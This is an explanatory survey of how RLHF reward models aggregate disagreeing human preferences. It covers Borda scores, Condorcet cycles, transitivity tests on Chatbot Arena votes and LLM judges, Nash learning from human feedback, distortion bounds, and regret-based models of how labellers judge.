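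The theorem does not set the weights. A person's utilities have no fixed scale, so we can multiply one student's utilities by ten, divide their weight by ten, and describe the same group preference. To say that everyone should count equally, we need to know that a unit of utility for one person is worth as much as a unit for another. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish this, because nobody can look into two minds and compare them. This matters in the Pell Grant example, where A is better if a unit for the minority is worth less than 0.47 of a unit for the majority.

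Every method of fitting rewards makes a comparison of this kind, whether or not its designers discuss it. The calculation above measured utility in units of choice noise, so someone with strong preferences who reads carelessly would have little influence. Borda's rule gives everyone the same range from their worst answer to their best, with equal steps in between, so a vegetarian's strong aversion to steak counts as much as a meat-eater's mild dislike of salad.

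Other critics reject Harsanyi's premises. Amartya Sen objected that a utility derived from choices among gambles may not measure how well off someone is, so a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Peter Diamond objected to imposing the independence axiom on the group. If two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally, many people think tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but the sum of utilities is the same either way. The theorem is a strong argument for adding up utilities if someone accepts the axioms for groups and already has a way to compare different people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* relies on the theorem when it treats average utility as the right target, and so do most claims that standard RLHF gets the "wrong" answer in cases like the Pell Grant.

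### Near-duplicate answers

Because a Borda score is an average over the other answers, it depends on which answers are in the dataset. If 70% of the labellers in the dinner example are meat-eaters, steak has a Borda score of 0.70 and risotto 0.65. Now suppose someone adds a second salad recipe almost identical to the first. Every labeller prefers risotto to it, so risotto's score rises to $(0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77$, while steak's stays at 0.70. Risotto now gets the highest reward, although nobody's opinion of steak or risotto has changed.

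This problem comes from fitting one set of scores to people who disagree. It differs from the red bus problem, which arises when people choose among more than two options, because labellers here see only two answers at a time. If a single set of scores reproduced every win rate exactly, extra copies of an answer would make no difference.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the effect with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeller, who valued food, art and romance differently. On the original dataset, the reward model scored descriptions about romance highest. After the team added near-copies of some descriptions, the reward model scored those about art highest. Because the labellers were simulated and the duplicates were added deliberately, the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

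Their fix weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, and multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. Two near-identical salads then split one salad's weight, and risotto's score returns to 0.65. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the weighted fit if similar answers have similar utilities for every labeller and the data reflect the true win rates for every pair. In the Paris study, where each answer had only one data point, the weighted scores also stayed roughly the same.

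The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar. A numerical representation of text might place two salad recipes close together even if one contains nuts and could kill someone with an allergy. The weights also reflect a judgement about which alternatives an answer should be compared against. They count each region of the answer space in proportion to its size, whereas the unweighted fit gives more influence to the kinds of answer the model writes often.

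### Overruling a unanimous preference

If all labellers prefer one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher. It does when each answer has its own separate score, because anyone who prefers the worse answer to some third answer also prefers the better one to it, so the better one has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model computes every score from the same limited set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can reverse a unanimous preference. The result covers rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features and a broad class of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

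Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one labeller. In a version with concrete numbers, each answer has a value for detail and a value for accuracy. The first answer has (1, 0), the second (0, 0) and the third (−0.1, 0.1). The labeller cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail, so they rank the first answer highest, then the third, then the second. If the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the weight on detail is about 1.00 and the weight on accuracy about 0.06. The third answer then scores −0.09 and the second scores 0, so the reward ranks them in the wrong order. Under this limit, more weight on accuracy means less on detail, which separates the first answer from both of the others. Getting the small difference between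 the second and third answers right would hardly reduce the loss.

When several labellers disagree, nobody needs to impose a limit on the weights. A large reward gap between two disputed answers raises the training loss on the labels that favour the lower-scoring answer, which keeps the weights from growing too large. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible rewards can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. All of these proofs use specially arranged answers. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which the linear model doesn't include.

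One way to preserve unanimous preferences, proposed by Ge and colleagues, is to drop the loss function and rank the answers from the top down. For each position, they consider the answers that some choice of feature weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and pick the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. The method requires that each labeller's ranking match some weighted sum of the features. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss function and change the data. With linear rewards, training preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart, and at least two labellers differ. Varying the distance alone can break this guarantee.

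*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the features and the data as given. It adds a correction to each answer's score and looks for the smallest total correction that respects unanimous preferences and as many majorities as possible. A new answer has no correction, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum of features for every preference it gets wrong. On one real dataset, this produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

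All three rest on the value judgement that a unanimous preference should be binding. That is hard to dispute unless all the labellers share a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong dose. Unanimity is rare in a large group, but Hollender and Kraiczy mainly have in mind a short list of written principles in place of labellers, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each used to rank the answers.

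### One labeller per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend standard practice against some of these criticisms. Developers usually have only one person judge each pair, so each pair's recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons it won. An answer that won all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted rewards reproduce it. They conclude that RLHF respects majorities in practice, and offer this as an explanation of its success.

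But with one label per pair, the majority on each pair is a single person. In the original dinner example, with 60% meat-eaters, suppose a different random labeller judges each of the three pairs. Steak wins both its comparisons with probability $0.6 \cdot 0.6 = 0.36$, and risotto wins both with probability 0.40. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle and all three recipes get the same score. So steak comes first less often than risotto, even though most people prefer steak to each of the other recipes. The theorem also gives every answer its own score, whereas a real network pools similar pairs from many prompts. Pooling brings back win rates between 0 and 1, and the argument requires every win rate to be exactly 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets.

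For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they recommend a small change, replacing each pair's labels with a single majority verdict before fitting. The fitted scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, a voting rule named after Arthur Copeland. Steak comes first because it beats both of its rivals. If each answer has its own score, this procedure respects unanimous preferences as well as majorities. Ge and colleagues show that for linear rewards it still respects consistent majorities but can overrule a unanimous preference, as can any rule based only on which side has the majority.

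According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already take the majority vote among labellers because they regard disagreement as noise. That is reasonable if the labellers are trying to spot the same factual error. If they have different values, the practice amounts to a strong form of majority rule, in which 51% counts for as much as 100%. In the Pell Grant example, a 51.4% win rate is treated as a unanimous verdict against mentioning the grant.

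### Remedies and the values behind them

The easiest remedy is to keep track of who gave which label. Suppose that nobody in one population cares whether answers are formal or casual, while in a second population half the people prefer formal answers by 2 units and half prefer casual ones by 2 units. With one comparison per person, formal answers win 50% of the time in both populations. With two comparisons per person, on different pairs, people choose the same style twice 50% of the time in the first population and 79% of the time in the second. Halpern and colleagues cite two papers showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences when utilities are linear in known features, under some further conditions. Labellers usually judge far more than two pairs, but developers often discard the record of who gave which label.

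A developer who knows how utilities are distributed across people still has to choose a rule for combining them. If one answer gives everybody a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the averages are equal. Multiplying people's utilities together, a rule known as Nash welfare, favours the first answer because it penalises inequality. The developer also needs a common scale for different people's utilities.

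*The Sign Estimator* tries to rank answers by average utility without tracking individuals. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of wrongly ordered pairs, much like Manski's method from 1975. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons, so matching as many labels as possible also puts the averages in the right order. On simulated people modelled on real survey respondents, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%. The Pell Grant population is lopsided, so the guarantee of correct ordering does not apply. The method in effect follows the majority on each pair, and A wins 51.4% of comparisons in that population, so it also prefers A.

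Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide spread indicates hidden context, and a developer can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of the distribution. With mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the reward model preferred the harmful answer from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking answers this way reflects a value judgement that strong objections should outweigh enthusiasm, even when few people object. This works well for harmful requests, but it would also suppress a joke that most people enjoy and a few dislike.

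Another option is to train several reward models instead of a single one, each for a group of labellers with similar preferences. A chatbot could then offer both a steak recipe and a risotto recipe, or ask about the user's diet and apply the matching model. The developer has to decide which groups get their own model. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring answers to each user may reinforce the views they already hold.

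The chatbot could also choose among the models at random, in proportion to the size of each group, and suggest steak 60% of the time and risotto 40%. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar standard, that the chatbot should give each answer in proportion to the share of people who favour it. This seems fair for recipes. But if a question has a correct answer and 40% of labellers get it wrong, the chatbot would repeat their mistake 40% of the time.

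## Preferences that no single score can represent

In the dinner example, a majority preferred steak to each of the other recipes, even though the reward model didn't give it the highest score. Suppose instead that there are three groups of labellers of equal size. Meat-eaters still rank steak first, then risotto, then salad. Vegetarians rank risotto first, then salad, then steak. The third group avoids carbohydrates and ranks salad first, then steak, then risotto. Two thirds of the labellers now prefer steak to risotto, two thirds prefer risotto to salad, and two thirds prefer salad to steak. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the 1780s.

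The odds are 2 to 1 in every pair, so the log-odds are $\ln 2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model they should equal differences between scores, and those differences cancel when we go round the cycle:

$$(r_{\text{steak}} - r_{\text{risotto}}) + (r_{\text{risotto}} - r_{\text{salad}}) + (r_{\text{salad}} - r_{\text{steak}}) = 0.$$

The log-odds add up to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$ instead, so no scores can fit. The best fit gives all three recipes the same score and predicts that every comparison is a toss-up. Changing the link function would not help, because steak would still have to score higher than risotto, risotto higher than salad, and salad higher than steak. The model has too few numbers to adjust. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, $n$ answers have $n(n-1)/2$ separate win rates but only $n-1$ free scores. Ten answers, for example, have 45 win rates but only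 9 free scores.

The log-odds can also fail to cancel when majorities do not cycle. If labellers had preferred C to A in 80% of comparisons in the Moon landing example, the sum would have been $\ln 2 + \ln 3 - \ln 4 \approx 0.41$, even though majorities would still have ranked C above B and B above A. Most of the evidence about chatbots concerns this much milder kind of failure.

### One person or many

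The same cycle can occur within one person. Suppose a labeller compares recipes on taste, price and speed. Steak tastes best, then risotto, then salad. Risotto is cheapest, then salad, then steak. Salad is quickest, then steak, then risotto. If the labeller always picks the recipe that is better on two of the three features, they choose steak over risotto, risotto over salad, and salad over steak. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported a related pattern in choices between gambles. Some people chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly equal, but the better chance when they differed a lot.

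Researchers disagree about how common intransitive preferences are. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed reflected real preferences rather than mistakes. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses in which violations of transitivity were relatively rare.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a violation. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, reclassified the participants of an earlier brain-imaging study using two established criteria. *Weak stochastic transitivity*, the mildest of the conditions described earlier, rules out cycles in what a person usually chooses. The *random preference model* requires only that a person's ranking be consistent at each moment, and allows it to change from one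 moment to the next. A diner whose tastes are randomly those of a meat-eater, a vegetarian or a carbohydrate-avoider each day satisfies the random preference model but violates weak stochastic transitivity.

Adding up the three win rates in a cycle can sometimes show which of the two sources produced it. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if every choice comes from a consistent ranking, the win rates add up to at most 2. The rates in the dinner cycle add up to exactly 2. If each rate were 80%, the total would be 2.4, and at least some labellers would have to be switching criteria between pairs. A developer could ask such a labeller which features should count. If the cycle comes from a group of consistent people, further questions would not remove it, because nobody has made a mistake.

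If every ranking is equally likely, a large group's majority preferences over three answers form a cycle about 9% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that with random rankings the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. These results are a poor guide to how often cycles occur in actual data, because real labellers agree with each other far more than random rankings would. For example, nearly all of them dislike gibberish.

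### Cycles in human votes on chatbots

Singh and Davidov (2026) write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that analysts rarely check the transitivity their models assume, although violations are common. For chatbots, the best human data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether one score per model could explain 15,001 of these votes, on 74 pairs among 32 models. The test uses a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. Measured in squared log-odds, the remainder is 100% of the total in the dinner example and 4.2% in the Arena votes. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% in the Arena votes ($p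 = 0.008$).

So a single score per model is slightly wrong. After a rough correction for noise, it loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For the dinner cycle it would lose 0.082 bits, about sixty times as much. No individual triangle of models stood out, and the result weakened to $p = 0.06$ when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side instead of dropping them.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Relative to unrelated models, log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts. The figure was 1.26 for different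 sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A likely reason is that similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them depends on the few things that differ.

This pattern widens gaps without reversing any, so it need not produce cycles. Bakshi and colleagues also fitted flexible models that allow cycles. These predicted new votes hardly any better, and did worse on pairs of language models that were not in the data used to fit them. This is fairly strong evidence that cycles are at most a minor feature of Arena votes.

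*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three older Arena models whose majority preferences form a cycle: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. It does not test whether chance could explain the cycle, and anyone who searches enough triples will find some cycles. On the other hand, Toyoda (2026) warns in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find a violation does not show that transitivity holds, and proposes a test that assumes a violation until the data rule one out.

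None of these studies measures quite what matters for RLHF. Arena votes pool many users and prompts, so they describe a crowd's preferences between models, whereas a reward model scores answers to one prompt. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs written by the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone. Some of the cyclic data used to test new methods is artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built its cycles by switching between ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, which shows that its method can learn a cycle but not that labellers produce them.

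Even small departures from the scoring model can put the fitted scores in the wrong order. Xing gives an example in which A is truly better than B and B is better than C, but labellers find B and C much easier to tell apart than the other pairs. In one version, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet the fitted scores put B above A. This is because they rank options by average win rate, known as the Borda score, which is 64% for B and 60% for A.

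### When the labeller is a language model

Developers often use a language model as the labeller, so its consistency matters too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) asked models to judge long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates alone do not show that the single-score model is wrong, because a labeller who followed Bradley–Terry exactly in the Moon landing example would still produce a cycle 14% of the time through noise.

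Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone is a sufficient explanation. They had seven open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B, compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. The models chose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings, several times each.

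The researchers then measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, which must hold if each item has one score and the noise is independent. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than such noise could explain, and they remained significant for every language model and task when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

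Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and uses one of them at random for each choice, like the diner whose tastes change daily. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one. But the mixture needed only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, and the violations were significant there too, so several rankings cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate their explanation from correlated noise, which Bakshi and colleagues suspect in the Arena votes.

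This study did not test whether models judge chatbot answers in the same way. If they do, asking the same model again would not solve the problem. Repeated labels average out independent errors, but here they would only measure the inconsistent win rates more precisely. The fitted scores would depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

### Richer representations expose more cycles

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list alone. Two answers with the same representation must therefore get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study what happens as the representation becomes more detailed.

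Let $\bar p$ be the share of labellers who prefer one answer to another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the representation cannot tell apart from this one. The reward model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, that of a predictor who knows every win rate, by exactly

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

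The embedding loss is the information lost by treating different answers as identical. The agreement cost measures how badly scores fit the win rates that remain visible. Dong and colleagues prove that this cost must be large if the log-odds around triples of answers sum to a value far from zero.

Suppose the representation records only whether a recipe contains rice, so steak and salad look the same. Steak beats risotto 2/3 of the time and salad beats it 1/3 of the time, so on average they beat it half the time and the cycle disappears. Equal scores fit this average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison, in natural-log units. If the representation distinguishes all three recipes, the cycle reappears and the embedding loss falls to zero. The best scores are still equal, so the predictions don't improve and the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

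Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues from the benchmark MT-Bench. They used existing language encoders to represent the real items. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, for both ordinary reward models and DPO.

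The decomposition does not support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the richest representation may not be the best one. If a new representation only adds detail to an old one, the reward model can still produce its old scores, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. A rise must come from the way the scores were fitted, or from a representation that did more than add detail. Extra detail can hurt when data is limited, but that is overfitting, which can happen even when preferences are perfectly transitive. It is safer to conclude that a bigger reward model cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from cycles.

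### Training as a game between two policies

If no score fits the preferences, the developer can train a policy without one. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which treats training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer labellers prefer wins. The developer looks for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every rival. The rival can be any policy, including one designed to exploit the other's weaknesses, whereas the policies we saw earlier were trained to beat a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy.

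Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many answers and the players may randomise. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither player can guarantee more than an even result. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that both can guarantee an even result.

We can solve the dinner cycle by hand. Let the policy suggest steak, risotto and salad with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against a rival that always suggests steak, the policy ties when it suggests steak, wins 1/3 of the time with risotto and wins 2/3 of the time with salad. Its win rate is therefore $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(c - b)$, which is at least 1/2 only if $c \ge b$. Similarly, the condition is $a \ge c$ against a rival that always suggests risotto, and $b \ge a$ against one that always suggests salad. All three conditions hold only if $a = b = c = \tfrac13$.

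Without a KL penalty or limit, this solution is the same as a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which picks the winner at random with the probabilities that solve the game. If one answer beats every other answer by majority, it always wins. In the original dinner example, where 60% of labellers were meat-eaters, Nash learning would therefore always suggest steak, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranked risotto first.

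When preferences form a cycle, an option's probability can rise even though fewer people put it first. Suppose meat-eaters grow to 40% of the labellers and the other two groups shrink to 30% each. Steak then beats risotto 70% of the time, risotto beats salad 70% of the time, and salad beats steak 60% of the time. The solution is 40% steak, 20% risotto and 40% salad. Salad's probability rises because it is the recipe that beats steak.

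### How much average utility each method can lose

Cycles are only part of the case for Nash learning. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare it with standard training by the average utility people get from the resulting policy. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same choice sharpness $\eta$ for everyone. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

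Their bounds use the quantity

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is 1.08 when $\eta = 1$, 2.5 when $\eta = 5$ and 5.0 when $\eta = 10$. With unlimited comparisons, the results are:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
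| Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | More than $D$, at most $D^2$; at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$; no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

Some loss is unavoidable because win rates understate strong preferences, as in the Pell Grant example. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and there are many answers. One person in a hundred gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from the rest, while the other 99 get 0.004 from every answer except A. Every comparison is then almost exactly even, so no method can pick out A, although its average utility is 0.010 and that of every other answer is about 0.0040. The ratio of these averages is 2.5, which is $D$.

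$D$ grows with $\eta$ because more comparisons fall on the flat part of the logistic curve when labellers choose more sharply. With utilities fixed between 0 and 1, the worst case therefore gets worse as labellers become more reliable.

The proof that Nash learning never does worse than $D$ is short. Let $U(\pi)$ be a policy's average utility, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy the KL limit allows. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\eta/4$, and for utility gaps between 0 and 1 it lies above the straight line joining its two ends, whose slope is $\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12$. It follows that the win rate of the Nash policy $\pi_N$ against $\pi^*$ exceeds 1/2 by at most

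$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,U(\pi_N) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi^*).$$

But $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, so this expression cannot be negative. Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_N) \le D$. The argument works for any KL limit because the same limit applies to both $\pi^*$ and $\pi_N$.

Standard training has no such protection, because its scores depend on comparisons with answers that the trained policy may never give. In an example based on the paper's proof, $\eta = 10$ and nearly all comparisons involve answer C, which the reference policy almost never produces. It gives A and B about half the time each. Out of every thousand people, 999 have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, while the other has a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B gets a higher score than A because one person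 in a thousand prefers it to C. The KL limit allows training to shift probability between A and B but not to C, so almost all the probability moves to B, which has an average utility of 0.001. A's average utility is about 0.1, a hundred times as much. Nash learning would choose A, because most people prefer A to B.

This failure requires a large mismatch between the answers that labellers compare and those the reference policy generates. In the InstructGPT project, most of the compared answers came from the fine-tuned model that also served as the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match. For that case, they know only the lower bound that also holds without a KL limit.

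### What Nash learning costs

The dinner policy gives three people who ask the same question three different recipes. Language models already vary their answers, which is harmless for recipes but harder to defend when the question is whether a tenant can withhold rent. A developer could remove the randomness by always giving the same one of the three answers, but whichever one the developer chose, two thirds of labellers would prefer one particular alternative.

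Training also becomes harder. If the current policy always suggests steak, the best reply is salad, the best reply to salad is risotto, and the best reply to risotto is steak, so a procedure that keeps moving to the best reply never settles. Averaging over many rounds or adding a KL penalty can fix this, but requires more computation or leads to a different solution. The developer also needs a model that judges two answers together. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank answers with such a model grows with the square of their number. Ranking 500 answers takes nearly 125,000 comparisons, while a reward model needs only 500 scores. The paper proposes splitting preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and modelling both.

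Like any majority rule, Nash learning ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, with no KL limit, it would always leave out the grant, even though including it gives higher average utility. This doesn't violate its distortion guarantee, which allows for some loss of average utility.

The guarantee depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every answer changes nobody's preferences, but it would reduce the ratio in the hundred-person example from 2.5 to about 1.006. Distortion is therefore meaningful only if zero utility has a definite meaning, such as an answer with no value, and if we can compare utilities between people.

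Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to typical data. Gölz and colleagues built their populations to make each method fail, while the Arena votes depart only slightly from what a single score would predict. Tests on controlled data have a similar limitation. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), for instance, compared RLHF with methods based on maximal lotteries using synthetic preferences among three colours. The strongest practical argument for Nash learning may be that its guarantee still holds under a KL limit, however the developer chose the pairs to compare.

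## What labellers judge, and who judges

Standard training and Nash learning both treat a label as the labeller's preference between two answers. In decision theory, though, outcomes have utility, and an answer is only a means to an outcome. A user who asks whether to quit their job and open a bakery cares whether the bakery survives, but the labeller sees only the two answers and never learns whether it did.

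Suppose one answer is warm and encouraging, while the other asks about savings and rent. A labeller might choose the first because it is nicer to read, or the second because they expect it to leave users better off or because a good financial adviser would say it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that "preference" can mean a liking, a disposition to choose, or an overall judgement that one option is better. A labeller may also be trying to teach the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who thought their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms in it.

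A labeller who forecasts consequences values an answer $y$ at

$$V(y) = \sum_o p(o \mid y)\,u(o),$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ and $p(o \mid y)$ is the labeller's own estimate of how likely the answer is to lead there. Say a surviving bakery is worth 10, a failed one −10, and staying in the job 0. The encouraging answer leads the user to open the bakery, and the cautious one leads them to stay. A labeller who gives the bakery a 60% chance values the encouraging answer at 2 and chooses it. One who gives it a 40% chance values it at −2 and rejects it. Both want the same things for the user, but their labels look just like those of two people with opposite values. The developer should treat the two cases differently, since facts about bakeries could settle the first disagreement and not the second.

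### Judging results or judging decisions

When labellers compare clips of a robot, the usual model assumes that they favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the *partial return*. They propose that people instead judge a clip's *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$. If chance plays no part, a clip that starts in $s_0$, earns rewards $r_t$ and ends in $s_T$ has

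$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and stands six steps from its goal, so that $V^*(s_0) = -6$. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. The first clip ends four steps from the goal and has a regret of $-6 - (-2 - 4) = 0$. The second ends eight steps away and has a regret of 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

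The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash −100, the first clip has the better partial return, 0 against −5. But it has the worse regret, 100 against 0, because the first car began safe and can no longer avoid the crash, while the second could not have done better than a scrape.

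This difference is relevant to the problem that labellers never choose between gambles. When chance matters, regret compares an action's *expected* total reward with the best expected total available. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. People who judge results without error rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whatever the size of the win, so nobody can tell from their labels whether the risk is worth taking. If the win is worth more than 10, people who judge decisions prefer the risky action even when it loses, and if it is worth less, they prefer the safe action even when the risky one wins. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret are always enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that labels based on partial return sometimes are not. The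 proof makes the demanding assumption that labellers know the odds and recognise the best course of action.

To see which model best fits people's choices, the team recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep cost \$50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. The workers then compared pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, which means it gave the observed choices a typical probability of 57%. The figures were 0.62 and 54% for partial return, and 0.69 and 50% for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the route that left the van better placed.

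Regret therefore describes these choices modestly better. With fewer than about 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with 180 or more both models always did. Unlike labellers of chatbot answers, the workers knew the exact rewards.

### Beliefs about what the model can do

Regret measures a clip against an agent that behaves perfectly from then on, but real labellers may imagine a less capable agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect agent in the formula with whatever agent the labeller imagines. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver, but if the trained car will steer imperfectly, a labeller who rewards that road may be teaching the car to take a route where it could go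 over the edge.

On this view, a labeller should pick whichever label leads to the better trained agent, even if the other clip shows better driving. The ideal labeller has accurate beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training. Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent acted randomly and how often simulated labellers expected it to. When the agent never acted randomly, accurate labellers produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 from labellers who expected random actions half the time. When it acted randomly half the time, accurate labellers produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 from those who expected no random actions. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but when the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, labellers who expected no random actions did better than accurate ones (3.11 against 1.47).

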